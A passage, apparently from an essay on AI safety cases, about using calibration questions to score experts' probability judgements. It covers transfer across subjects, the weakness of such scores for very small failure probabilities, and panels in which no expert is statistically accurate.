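One reply is that calibration questions can be useful without exactly matching what experts have to estimate. In the Great Lakes study, experts had to estimate what fishing would have been like if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. Nobody can observe that, but the calibration questions, asked before the 2006 figures were published, covered the actual state of fishing and other uses of the lakes that year. Burgman and colleagues suggest other sources of questions, including unpublished results, past cases and data from other places. For an AI system, analysts might ask experts to predict test results they haven't seen, or to estimate how often testers got past an earlier model's safeguards.

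Experts' answers to nearby questions are more useful for identifying poor judgment than for confirming good judgment. If an expert's 90% ranges miss half of the test results for a model, reviewers have reason to doubt equally narrow ranges about its behaviour in use. Success is weaker evidence, because test results are easier to predict and the expert's accuracy carries over only if the model behaves in use much as it did in the tests.

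*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) offers some evidence on how far scores carry over from one subject to another, although it doesn't concern safety cases. It treats language models as the experts and weights their answers by how they did on seed questions. A single score for each model worked well when the models were about equally reliable across subjects. Separate scores for each subject gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though not the best result on every measure. A safety case that relies on an expert's score should explain why skill on the test questions would carry over to the claim at issue, so that reviewers can challenge that step.

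These scores help little with very small probabilities. Suppose an expert says that a dangerous failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ten questions with 90% ranges can't test that claim. Even if the expert had made 1,000 separate predictions like this and none of the failures had occurred, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the stated figure.

Testing can also show that a panel has no reliable judge. In about a fifth of the studies that Colson and Cooke examined, no expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. If that happened in a safety case, the developer would need other evidence for the claim, or would have to limit use of the system until such evidence existed.
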